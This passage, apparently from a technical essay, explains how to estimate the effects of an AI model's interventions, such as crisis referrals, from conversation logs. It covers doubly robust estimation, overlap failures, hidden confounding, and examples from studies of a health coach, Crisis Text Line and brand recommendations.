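| 0.001 | 90.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 0.0005 | 90.2% | 173.5% | 84.3% |
| 0.0002 | 90.2% | 432.2% | 75.5% |

At an estimate of 0.0005, the first factor is $2-1=1$, and the bias is $0.98\times3$, or about 2.9 points. This exceeds the 1.8-point effect the analyst is looking for, and is as large as the bias of the outcome model alone, but in the opposite direction. At 0.0002, the first factor is 4 and the bias is about 12 points, so the corrected estimate is much worse than the one from the fairly good outcome model alone.

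In general, the correction reduces the outcome model's bias only when the estimated propensity is more than half the true one. Overestimating the propensity is less harmful because it shrinks the correction, which at worst leaves the bias unchanged. A propensity of 0.1% is easy to underestimate by half, especially when it is estimated from a few hundred new replies per conversation.

When the estimated propensity is too low, weighting alone gives impossible results that an analyst would notice, but the doubly robust estimates of 84.3% and 75.5% look plausible. Checking the total weight can reveal the problem, because it should be close to the number of conversations. With an estimated propensity of 0.0005, it would be about 198,000 in a log of 100,000. Dividing the correction by the average weight would remove nearly all of the bias here, because the estimated propensity is wrong by the same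 factor in every ordinary conversation. This would not help much if the estimate were too low in some ordinary conversations and too high in others, because the total weight could then look right.

Double robustness doesn't protect against hidden confounding. Among conversations with the same recorded $x$, those with an intervention may have been headed for a worse outcome for reasons missing from the log. An outcome model can then predict the recorded outcomes perfectly and still be wrong about $m$, and the correction will be zero because it is computed from the model's prediction errors. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) makes this point about logs in which users chose the language model themselves, since the same traits can influence which model they choose and how they judge its replies.

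### Cross-fitting

The derivation of the bias treated $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ as fixed before the analyst looked at the outcomes. Fitting them to the same conversations used to compute the correction can eliminate the correction. For example, a flexible outcome model might memorise which 86 of the 98 ordinary users with an intervention resolved their problems. Its errors on those conversations, and therefore the correction, would be zero, whatever the model predicted for the other 97,902 users.

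The simplest solution is to fit the models on one part of the log and compute the estimate on the rest, but then each part is used for only one of the two steps. *Cross-fitting* uses every part for both. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the models on four of them, applies the formula to the fifth, and repeats this with each of the other parts held out. The final estimate is the average of the five results. Jiang and Li, who call this "k-fold" estimation, used only two parts because their models took so long to fit.

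Rare interventions make it harder to choose the number of parts. With two parts, each outcome model learns from about 49 ordinary conversations with an intervention, and with five parts, about 78. It also makes sense to keep all of one user's conversations in the same part, because otherwise the model's predictions for one conversation may rely on that user's other conversations. An analyst who has stored propensities and an outcome model trained elsewhere, such as an existing AI judge, doesn't need cross-fitting.

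### Correcting several decisions

When the assistant has several chances to intervene, the correction works backwards from the end of the conversation. Let $\hat Q_t(H_t,A_t)$ be the predicted total outcome from decision $t$ onwards if the assistant takes action $A_t$ and follows the target policy after that. Let $\hat V_t(H_t)$ be the average of these predictions over the actions the target policy might take, and let $\rho_t$ be the importance ratio for decision $t$ alone. Jiang and Li's estimator is

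$$D_t=\hat V_t(H_t)+\rho_t\bigl(R_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q_t(H_t,A_t)\bigr),$$

with $D_{T+1}=0$ after the last decision. The analyst computes $D_1$ for each conversation and averages. At every step this is the one-turn formula again, with the outcome replaced by what the log recorded at that step plus the corrected estimate for the rest of the conversation.

When the estimator is written out in full, the correction at decision $t$ is weighted by the product of all the ratios up to $t$, so long conversations are again a problem. For a policy of always intervening, the earlier log with five chances to intervene has too few matching conversations to correct the model's predictions beyond the second intervention. After that, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about people who receive repeated warnings.

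Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the whole history matters. Their estimator reaches this limit if its outcome model is perfect. If 88% of problems would be resolved after five interventions, the limit for this log corresponds to a standard error of at least 1,800 percentage points. An analyst can get a smaller standard error only by accepting some bias or making further assumptions, such as that different histories lead to the same state.

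### An AI judge in place of a fitted model

Companies that compare language models often have few human ratings for an old model's replies and none for a new model's. An AI judge can serve as the outcome model by rating the new replies, and the human ratings can be used to correct the judge's ratings. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studies the doubly robust estimator in this setting.

They found that when two models seldom write similar replies, the correction for the judge's errors is usually close to zero. The weights average 1 over many samples, but only because a few samples contain enormous weights. In a typical sample, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the estimate is roughly what the judge alone would give. In the rare sample with a huge weight, the estimate is far too high or too low.

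Xiang and colleagues' alternative compares replies by meaning instead of exact wording. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then gives more weight to old replies that resemble the new model's. In one test, they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models, using votes on different models' answers and a panel of small AI judges. They combined the judges in two ways, and the doubly robust estimate was wrong by an average of 8.8 percentage points with one and 13.0 with the other. A correction without weights did about as well, at 8.6 and 12.4 points, while weighting by meaning reduced the error to 4.9 and 2.9. However, the doubly robust estimator was at a disadvantage because the researchers did not have the models' token probabilities and used a classifier to estimate the ratios.

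Weighting by meaning assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar replies, which is less safe to assume for interventions. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only in a negation can have almost the same representation. Similarly, a long reply that ends with a crisis number may have much the same representation as the reply without it, even though the number is the intervention whose effect the analyst wants to estimate.

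### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae combined weighting with a doubly robust estimator to study when an AI health coach should use tools. Seven students held 23 sessions with the coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

The log did not include the coach's propensities, so the researchers used cross-fitted classifiers to estimate from the log how likely the coach was to use each tool and to write a concise or detailed reply. They multiplied the two probabilities and capped the resulting weights at 50. For the choice of tool, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If a tool had a true probability of 0.40 and an estimated one of 0.24, then by the product formula two thirds of the outcome model's error would remain, with its sign reversed.

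They used self-normalised weighting to score each policy on its objective results, which combine tool success with a measure of engagement. To score each policy on user satisfaction, they used a doubly robust estimator with an extra adjustment for replies that users had not rated.

| Policy | Objective results | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
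| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Follow simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Follow rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the best combined score, although it does worse than never using one on both other measures. Ozolcer and Bae explain that the columns are not additive because they use different weights and estimators. The objective column weights tool success and engagement equally. In the combined score, tool success counts two and a half times as much as engagement for users with high health literacy, and the two count equally for users with low health literacy. Satisfaction counts more for the low-literacy group than for the high-literacy group.

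Such weights can change the order of the policies, since a policy's gain on tool success may offset its loss on engagement. But readers cannot reconstruct the combined score from the published columns, so they cannot check how much of the 0.304 comes from the weights and how much from noise. The choice of weights is also a judgement about what matters for each user, and here it seems to determine which policy ranks first.

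The differences between always and never using a tool varied widely by type of user:

| Health literacy | Confidence in own abilities | Difference in objective results | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

With seven users split into four groups, at least one row describes a single person. Three of the four groups had better objective results with tools, yet the overall estimate was worse. That could happen if the fourth group supplied more than half of the conversation, or if the weights gave the two policies different mixes of users. Either way, the overall comparison depends heavily on one or two people.

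Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and narrow, but conclude that their method is stable enough to guide changes to the coach without new user trials. That conclusion goes further than the data support. The intervals come from resampling the 23 sessions, so the range from 0.001 to 0.524 mostly reflects how much the result might change with other sessions from the same seven students, and doesn't show how the coach would do with new students.

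## Why the estimators fail when interventions are rare and concentrated

The log in the running example contains 898 interventions, but 89% of them were in the 2% of conversations that were high-risk. Only about 100 were in the other 98%, which makes the effect of intervening everywhere hard to measure, even though a survey of 898 people can estimate a percentage to within about three points.

The table compares three logs of 100,000 conversations, each with 898 interventions. The last column gives the log size needed to detect the effect of −1.8 points with 80% power, meaning that four out of five logs of that size would give a statistically significant result.

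| Where the 898 interventions fall | Standard error of the effect over all conversations | Conversations needed to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all conversations | 1.1 points | 310,000 |
| 800 in high-risk conversations, 98 in ordinary ones | 3.2 points | 2.6 million |
| All in high-risk conversations | no estimate possible | no number is enough |

In the top row, interventions are rare but not concentrated, and a log three times as large solves the problem. Concentrating the same number of interventions in one kind of conversation multiplies the required log size by more than eight. If some conversations never receive an intervention, more data of the same kind does not help.

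More interventions don't make the estimate more precise if they are added in high-risk conversations, where interventions are already common. If the assistant intervened in 80% of high-risk conversations instead of 40%, the log would contain almost twice as many interventions, but the standard error would still be 3.2 points. Another 98 interventions in ordinary conversations would reduce it to 2.3.

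### The variance floor

Let $\sigma^2(x)$ be the variance of the outcome, with an intervention, among conversations with the same $x$. For the policy of always intervening, the variance of an estimate from a large log cannot be lower than

$$\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)}\right]+\operatorname{Var}\{m(X,1)\}\right),$$

unless the analyst assumes something about how outcomes depend on $x$. The second term reflects chance variation in which conversations enter the log, and here it is negligible. In the first term, high-risk conversations contribute $0.02\times0.25/0.4=0.0125$ and ordinary ones $0.98\times0.1056/0.001\approx103.5$. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 3.2 points.

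Tan (2007), in *Comment*, points out that this limit becomes large or even infinite where propensities approach zero, whether the analyst uses weighting or an outcome model. The log has 98 outcomes to represent 98,000 ordinary conversations. With exact propensities, the analyst knows how many conversations each outcome represents, but not how the others would have ended. Even a perfect outcome model can only bring a doubly robust estimator down to the same limit, because large weights multiply the chance variation that remains, as *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) explains.

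An analyst can get below the floor by making an assumption. The constant-effect regression did this, and its estimate was heavily biased as a result. Tan calls outcome modelling "aggressive" for this reason and weighting "conservative". He also warns that ordinary checks of a model's fit cannot reveal errors where interventions hardly ever occur, since the checks use the same conversations as the model. Weighting, by contrast, produces large weights that an analyst can see.

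The floor for the effect over all conversations is almost the same as for the policy of always intervening, because outcomes without an intervention are plentiful. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of conversations is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times103.6}{0.0176^2}\approx2.6\text{ million},$$

or 26 times the present log. A randomised test with even odds would need roughly 10,000.

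The effect in conversations where the assistant intervened is much easier to estimate. The log already records the outcomes of those 898 conversations with an intervention, and it has many similar conversations without one for comparison. The standard error is about 2 points, so the effect of +8.7 points is more than four standard errors from zero. The log can therefore show convincingly that the existing interventions help, but it can't show whether intervening in every conversation would help or harm.

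### When some conversations never receive an intervention

Suppose that all 898 interventions had been in high-risk conversations. The log would still reveal an effect of +10 points there, and it would show that users resolve 90% of ordinary problems without an intervention. It would contain no information about ordinary problems with one, so that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The effect over all conversations would then lie between

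$$0.02\times10+0.98\times(0-90)=-88\quad\text{and}\quad0.02\times10+0.98\times(100-90)=+10\text{ points}.$$

This range is 98 points wide because 98% of conversations are ordinary. A longer log would not narrow it, but an assumption might. If the analyst assumes that the intervention changes the resolution rate for ordinary problems by at most 5 points in either direction, the range shrinks to between −4.7 and +5.1. To conclude that the overall effect is positive, the analyst would have to assume that any harm in ordinary conversations is below about 0.2 points, which comes close to assuming the answer.

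Standard software may give no warning. A regression with a constant effect would extend the +10 points to every conversation and report a standard error of 2.2. Self-normalised weighting would use only high-risk conversations and estimate that always intervening resolves 50% of problems, compared with 89% without interventions, an effect of −39 points. The effective sample size would rise from 102 to 898 because all the weights would now be equal. The total weight would reveal the problem, since it would be only 2,000 in a log of 100,000 conversations.

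Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether effective sample size can warn of large errors when evaluating rules that treat a fixed share of people. When the propensities were exact, it was fairly good at ranking different logs by their risk of a large error, but weak at ranking candidate policies within one log. With a poor propensity model, the ranking of logs was almost completely reversed.

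### Two slightly wrong models

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) tested whether a doubly robust estimator is safe to use when both of its models are only a little wrong, as might be expected because its bias is a product of their two errors. The test used simulated data loosely modelled on a study of dieting and body mass among high-school students.

The task was to estimate an average whose true value was 210, with about half of the outcomes missing. Estimating the average outcome with an intervention is the same problem when only some conversations in the log had one. Four hidden variables determined both the outcomes and the probability of observing them. The analyst saw four distorted versions of these variables and fitted the obvious models, a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity. Both looked trustworthy. The linear regression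 explained 81% of the variance in one typical sample, and each wrong model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the corresponding correct model.

Kang and Schafer repeated this on 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each:

| Method, with both models slightly wrong | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalised weighting | +5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
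| Doubly robust | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

The doubly robust estimator worked as expected when either model was right, with a root-mean-square error of 1.75 or less. When both were wrong, it was the worst of the three. Its root-mean-square error was 157 because of a few samples with very large errors, but its median error was also more than four times that of regression. With samples of 200, the root-mean-square error had been only 13, so more data made it worse. Other doubly robust estimators did much better than this one, though none beat regression.

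This failure came from the few people whose estimated propensities were close to zero, and it did not require observed outcomes to be rare overall. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation in *Comment* and found one person whose weight should have been about 39 but was estimated as 17,068. The doubly robust estimate for the sample containing that person was −2,213. Removing that sample and one other from the 1,000 reduced the variance of the estimates from 6,854 to 890.

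Robins and colleagues objected that the simulation favoured regression, whether by luck or by "cherry-picking". When they kept the same simulated people but swapped which outcomes were observed and which were missing, regression had a bias of about 5 and a larger mean squared error than any of the other methods in samples of 1,000. In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing the example for its result and said they had expected it to show the benefits of double robustness. They did not recommend relying on regression alone, and said it had done well in their example because its errors for the people with missing outcomes happened to cancel out.

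The more useful lesson from the exchange is that an analyst could not have reliably told from the observed data which version of the problem they faced. Robins and colleagues conclude that when weights vary this much, no single estimator is adequate. They advise either not estimating the overall average or reporting how the estimate changes across many pairs of models.

A better propensity model can prevent some of these failures. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, replaced the logistic regression with boosting, which combines many simple models and tends to avoid extreme predictions outside the bulk of the data. The doubly robust estimator's error fell from 51.3 times that of regression to 0.9 times. However, the tiny propensities in this simulation were mostly wrong. In the running example, a propensity of 0.1% is correct, and a method that raised it to 1% would remove nine tenths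 of the necessary correction to the outcome model.

Li's results are also more favorable to doubly robust estimation. Replacing exact propensities with estimated ones raised the failure rate of plain weighting from 6.3% of test settings to between 37% and 63%, but barely affected the doubly robust estimator. However, Li kept the true propensities at or above 2%, which is 20 times the intervention rate in the example's ordinary conversations.

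### Why adjusting for more text reduces overlap

Analysts want to adjust for as much of the conversation as possible to avoid hidden confounding, but this makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose the assistant intervenes in half of all conversations, and each of many cues, such as a mention of pain or a late hour, appears in 60% of the conversations with an intervention and 40% of those without. If the cues are otherwise unrelated, each cue present multiplies the odds of an intervention by 1.5, and each cue absent divides them by 1.5.

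Each cue is a weak predictor, but many cues together nearly determine whether the assistant intervenes. With ten cues, a typical conversation with an intervention has six of them, and its propensity is 69%. With 100 cues, it has 60, and the odds of an intervention are $1.5^{60-40}$, or about 3,300 to 1. A typical conversation without an intervention has a propensity of 0.03%.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. If all propensities stay within fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%, the average difference between the two groups must shrink towards zero as the number of variables grows, unless the variables largely repeat one another. Full conversation text is an extreme case because it contains thousands of possible cues and a language model can respond to any of them. An assistant that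 is good at recognising when people need help also tends to be predictable, so its logs have poor overlap. Sampling randomness preserves some overlap, but only where the model gives a substantial probability to both intervening and not intervening.

An analyst needs to adjust only for those predictors of intervention that also affect the outcome. Suppose that half of the ordinary conversations in the running example mention a medicine. The assistant intervenes in 0.19% of these and 0.01% of the others, but the mention doesn't affect whether users resolve their problems. Ignoring it would cause no bias, while adjusting for it would raise the standard error from 3.2 to 7.4 points, because only about five interventions would represent the 49,000 conversations that don't mention a medicine.

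Gui and Veitch (2023) apply this idea to text in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They study treatments that are properties of the text itself, such as the politeness of an email, so the full text reveals the treatment. Their method trains a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with and without the treatment. It then estimates propensities from those two predictions instead of from the text, which excludes cues that reveal the treatment but don't help predict the outcome.

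For an assistant's logs, the method would have only 98 examples from ordinary conversations to learn which cues affect outcomes after an intervention. It might miss one, which would bring back confounding. It also can't remove a cue that does affect outcomes. In the running example that cue is the risk class, so the standard error would stay at 3.2 points.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution and that their spread can be estimated well from the log. Both assumptions can fail when a few conversations carry most of the weight.

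Suppose the analyst divides the ordinary conversations in the running example into ten equally large topics. Each topic has about ten interventions, after which users fail to resolve about one problem in eight. By chance, 31% of such topics will have no failures in the log. The estimated success rate for those topics will be 100%, and the usual formula will give a standard error of zero. On average, the intervention would therefore appear to be perfect, with complete certainty, in three of the ten topics. By contrast, an exact binomial interval for ten successes out of ten runs from 69% to 100%.

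A smaller log can produce the same error in its main result. In 31% of logs with 10,000 conversations, the simplest outcome model would estimate that always intervening resolves about 99% of problems, when the true figure is 87.24%. The interval around the estimate would be less than one percentage point wide.

Robins and colleagues found a related pattern in the simulated data, even with correct propensities. Most samples contained nobody with a very large weight, and their weighted estimates tended to be somewhat too low. The few samples that did contain such a person gave estimates that were far too high. In a typical sample, the analyst sees no sign that such a large weight was possible, so the interval is too narrow.

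Kang and Schafer give a rule of thumb that bias makes confidence intervals unreliable once it exceeds about 40% of the standard deviation of the estimates. For their regression, the bias was 18% of the standard deviation with samples of 200 and 56% with samples of 1,000. The bias stayed small in absolute terms, but the larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Some intervals need no normal approximation. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid no matter how often an analyst checks the data or when the analyst stops. They require exact logging probabilities and outcomes with a known range. For the policy of always intervening in the running example, the simplest version, without an outcome model, gives an interval from about 44% to 100%. Part of this width comes from allowing repeated checks, but much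 of it arises because the log supports only weak guarantees about a policy so unlike the one that produced it.

### Relying more on the outcome model

Several remedies keep the original question but rely more on the outcome model to answer it. The mildest is to fit that model differently. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) chooses the model's parameters to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the average prediction error. In the example, a simple regression fitted this way would mainly fit the 98 ordinary conversations with large weights, and the standard error would fall from 3.4 points to the floor of 3.2.

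*Shrinkage* reduces the largest weights in the doubly robust correction. Su and colleagues derive two versions by minimising upper limits on the mean squared error. If the analyst assumes nothing about the quality of the outcome model, the result is ordinary clipping. If the limit takes that quality into account, each weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda}{w^2+\lambda}\,w,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. A value of zero leaves only the outcome model, and a very large value gives the usual doubly robust estimate. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, a weight of 100 falls to 50, but a weight of 1,000 falls to about 10. The rarest interventions therefore end up counting less than moderately rare ones.

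Shrinking the weights helps only if the outcome model is accurate enough. The earlier model predicted 91% instead of 88% for ordinary conversations with an intervention. With $\lambda$ set to a million, which halves the weights of 1,000, the typical error is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the model alone and 3.2 for the full correction. The error is still larger than the effect of 1.8 points. If the model were 10 points off, as the constant-effect regression is, the same shrinkage would make the estimate worse. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the log, because the estimate of the model's error is based on 98 conversations and has a standard error of 3.3 points.

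*Switching* goes further. In *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) suggest using only the outcome model where the estimated propensity is below some threshold, and a doubly robust estimate elsewhere. Kang and Schafer liked the idea. With a threshold of 1%, the estimates for all ordinary conversations, which are 98% of the total, would come from the outcome model alone and would depend on whether it is right about them.

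Methods that don't need the probabilities of replies make a different assumption. *OTROPE*, by Xiang and colleagues, compares replies by meaning. It chooses its weights by *optimal transport*, which finds the smallest total distance needed to turn the set of old, rated replies into the set of new ones. In its basic form, this amounts to matching each new reply to the nearest rated one and assuming that the AI judge makes the same error on both.

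To evaluate a policy of always intervening, the analyst would need to match 98,000 ordinary conversations. If they were all matched to the 98 ordinary conversations that had an intervention, each of the 98 would again represent about 1,000 conversations. If they were matched to referrals in high-risk conversations, or to similar replies without a referral, the estimate would depend on the differences the analyst wants to measure. Matching by meaning can only replace the missing outcomes with an assumption about similarity.

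OTROPE also estimates how a rater would score the new replies, not what would happen to the people who received them. A company can check the estimated scores by paying someone to rate more replies, but nobody can observe whether a user would have resolved a problem after a referral that the assistant never gave.

### Asking a question that the log can answer

Other remedies change the population or the policy. *Trimming* drops conversations with propensities close to 0 or 1, which leaves only the high-risk ones in the running example. The estimated effect in those conversations is +10 points, with a standard error of 2.3. This is the right estimate for a company deciding whether to intervene in all high-risk conversations. According to Robins and colleagues, most investigators prefer trimming to estimating an overall effect when overlap is incomplete.

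Trimming has to remove conversations both with and without an intervention. An analyst who deleted only the 98 conversations with weights of 1,000 would still have 97,902 ordinary conversations in the comparison group and nothing to compare them with. Kang and Schafer advise against deleting observations just because their weights are large, since those observations contain the most information about the missing outcomes.

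*Overlap weights* avoid a sharp cutoff. They weight each conversation by the probability of the action the assistant did not take, so no weight can exceed 1. A high-risk conversation with an intervention has a weight of 0.6, and an ordinary one without an intervention has a weight of 0.001. The comparison of paired drafts uses the same weights. The estimate is about +8 points with a standard error of 2, and it describes the conversations in which the assistant could most easily have acted either way. It is useful for judging close decisions, but few companies will have a policy that applies to exactly this mixture of conversations.

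A question closer to what a company might actually do is whether the assistant should intervene somewhat more often wherever it already does. The analyst multiplies the odds of an intervention by a number $\delta$, so the new propensity is

$$q(x)=\frac{\delta\,e(x)}{\delta\,e(x)+1-e(x)}.$$

If $\delta$ is 2, no importance weight can exceed 2, however small the original propensity. Overlap cannot fail, because a conversation that had no chance of an intervention still has none. The table shows the true gain over the logging policy and how precisely the log could estimate it:

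| Odds multiplied by | Intervention rate, high-risk | Intervention rate, ordinary | Additional problems resolved per 100,000 conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 0.2% | +32 | 8 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.0% | +76 | 36 |
| 100 | 99% | 9.1% | −59 | 290 |

Doubling the odds of intervention adds about 440 interventions and produces a gain that is clearly detectable in the log. Multiplying the odds by ten produces a larger gain, but the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. Multiplying them by a hundred causes net harm, because the slight harm in ordinary conversations outweighs the benefit in high-risk ones, but the log is far too small for this net harm to be detectable.

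## Hidden reasons for intervening and errors in the labels

All the estimates so far assume that the log contains every reason for intervening that also affects the outcome. They also assume that someone has correctly labeled which replies were interventions and which problems users resolved. A real log may meet neither condition, even if it contains every word the user and the assistant wrote.

### Reasons that the transcript leaves out

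A log that includes the model's exact input contains everything about the user that could influence the model's reply. But many logs contain only the visible messages, and other programs, and sometimes people, also help decide whether a user receives an intervention.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses when there is a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may therefore answer a harmless-looking question cautiously because of something the user wrote days before. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, so an analyst who reads the log months later may find the cautious answer but not the reason for it.

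Account data can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the hours when the user is active. Users the system treats as minors may receive more interventions, and their problems may also turn out differently.

OpenAI has also tested switching ChatGPT to a different model for single messages on sensitive or emotional topics, according to a company statement that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. If the substitute model refers people for help more often and gives better advice, an analyst who doesn't know about the switch will attribute the benefit of the advice to the referral.

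Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a separate classifier that scans conversations and triggers a banner with crisis resources. If the classifier reads only text that is also in the log, it creates no hidden confounding, though it may leave no overlap between conversations with and without the banner. But the banner isn't part of the model's reply, so a log of messages would show conversations with the banner as having no intervention.

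People can intervene too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature in which trained staff review signs of serious self-harm risk and may then alert someone the user has chosen. If the same signs also prompt a referral in the chat, an analyst may mistake the effect of a call from that person for the effect of the referral.

Confounding can also return when the analyst adjusts for only a summary of a complete record. Suppose a user mentions that the pills are already on the table, and the assistant responds with a referral. If a risk score groups this conversation with one about a bad week at work, adjusting for the score does not account for the reason for the referral. Analysts use such scores because adjusting for the full text can destroy overlap.

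### Forty-nine conversations in the wrong class

Suppose that 49 of the 98 interventions in the example's "ordinary" conversations were really in high-risk ones. The assistant had read a note about an earlier conversation, for example, while the risk class in the log came from the current text alone. Users would resolve about 88% of the problems in the 49 ordinary conversations and 50% in the other 49, which averages 69%. The estimated effect over all conversations would be

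$$0.02\times10+0.98\times(69-90)\approx-20\ \text{points}.$$

If the assistant intervened in 40% of these hidden high-risk conversations, as it did in the others, the log would contain only about 122 of them. The true effect would still be about −1.7 points. Misclassifying one "ordinary" conversation in 800 would therefore move the estimate by almost 19 points. With a standard error of about 4.6 points, the analyst would seem to have strong evidence of serious harm.

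Weighting and doubly robust estimation can't correct this error, because both use the same wrong risk class. Comparing pairs of drafts, one shown and one stored, would avoid it. The estimated effect in conversations where the assistant intervened is also less sensitive to the error, because each of the 98 conversations counts once instead of a thousand times. That estimate would be +6.6 points, compared with a true value of +9.3.

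### Crisis counsellors and the people they answer

Zhang and colleagues dealt with hidden circumstances in the logs of Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people by text message. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. They asked whether the service would do better by giving more conversations to counsellors with a certain habit, such as writing long messages. They measured whether the person seeking help rated the conversation as helpful, and whether it came to a proper close or that person stopped replying.

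The first bias they formalise comes from the way conversations reach counsellors. Let $\mu(a,b)$ be the average outcome if a counsellor with $a$'s habits handled the conversations that $b$ received. A simple comparison of counsellors $J$ and $K$ then has two parts:

$$\mu(J,J)-\mu(K,K)=\underbrace{\mu(J,J)-\mu(K,J)}_{\text{effect of the habits}}+\underbrace{\mu(K,J)-\mu(K,K)}_{\text{bias from assignment}}.$$

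The bias is the difference that would remain if both sets of conversations had gone to a counsellor with $K$'s habits. It can arise when counsellors work at different times. For example, 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. The service assigns conversations roughly at random within a shift, so Zhang and colleagues compared only counsellors on the same shift.

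The second bias arises because counsellors react to their clients. A counsellor who often writes "you're welcome" may have had grateful clients. Averaging over many conversations doesn't solve this, because the same clients also influence the counsellor's success rate. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones. A grateful client in the tenth conversation could make the counsellor look warmer but could not raise the measured success rate.

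Some apparent effects shrank a great deal. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close, but most of that association disappeared when habits and outcomes were measured in separate conversations. What remained was not statistically significant after the comparison within shifts. The original association was nearly circular, because abandoning a conversation makes it shorter. The apparent benefit of positive language was also mostly due to circumstances. The associations between good ratings and two other habits, writing longer messages and echoing the client's words, weakened less.

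Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would do better. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for proper closes, the latter barely better than chance.

A company could use this design if it assigned users at random to several versions of an assistant. It would measure how often each version warns people in one set of conversations and how users fare in a separate set. But with three or four versions instead of thousands of counsellors, it could not separate the effect of warnings from the effects of everything else that differs between versions. Even with thousands of counsellors, a habit may reflect some other trait that affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point out that counsellors who write more may be more eloquent, in which case telling others to write more might achieve nothing.

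### Brand recommendations

In the marketing study *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) examined whether people look up a brand because an assistant has named it. With users' consent, they linked conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to records of the same users' web browsing. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells such measurements.

Researchers compared the week after a conversation with three earlier weeks for the same person. Across all brand mentions, visits to the brand's website rose by 2.4 percentage points. But visits were already 1.7 points above the comparison level in the three days before the conversation, which the assistant could not have caused. Many mentions were of products people already used, as in a question about a Netflix download.

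Iannelli and Ai therefore looked at recommendations to people who had shown no interest in the brand during the previous week. Searches for the brand rose by 4.3 points and visits to its website by 2.4. In a subset with suitable comparison brands, searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.4 points, while searches for similar brands that the reply didn't mention rose by only 0.6. This is good evidence that the increase wasn't just due to people shopping more that week.

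Another of their checks is less convincing. The estimated effects were larger among people with no observed interest for 28 days, but those 28 days include all three comparison weeks. The baseline for this group is therefore zero by construction, which inflates the estimated increase.

The study also shows that differences between users can look like differences between assistants. Recommendations from ChatGPT appeared to raise searches by 6.6 points and those from Gemini by 1.5. Among people who used both, the two effects did not differ significantly.

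Iannelli and Ai say they cannot rule out that what a user already wanted led to both the assistant's recommendation and the user's later search. For example, someone who tells the assistant they want detailed maps on a running watch may get a recommendation for Garmin for that reason, but might have looked up Garmin anyway. Estimates of the effect of an assistant's warnings have the same problem when the user's words prompt both the warning and the later action. Adjusting for the full conversation would help, but Iannelli and Ai compare brands and time periods rather than conversations with the same content.

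### How strong would a hidden reason have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how much an estimate could change if hidden confounding had a given strength. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, use a model in which a hidden reason $U$ can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\le\Lambda.$$

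Here $e(x)$ is the propensity given what the log contains, and $e(x,u)$ is the propensity given the hidden reason as well. If $\Lambda$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Users resolved 50% of their problems in the 800 high-risk conversations with an intervention and 40% in the 1,200 without one, so the estimated effect is +10 points. With $\Lambda=1.25$, users who would resolve their problems without an intervention could be up to 1.25 times as common among the 800 as among the 1,200. At that upper limit, users in the 800 would have resolved $1.25\times40\%=50\%$ of their problems anyway, and the effect would be zero. If such users were instead less common among the 800 by the same factor, users in the 800 would have resolved only $40\%/1.25=32\%$ without an intervention, and the effect would be +18 points.

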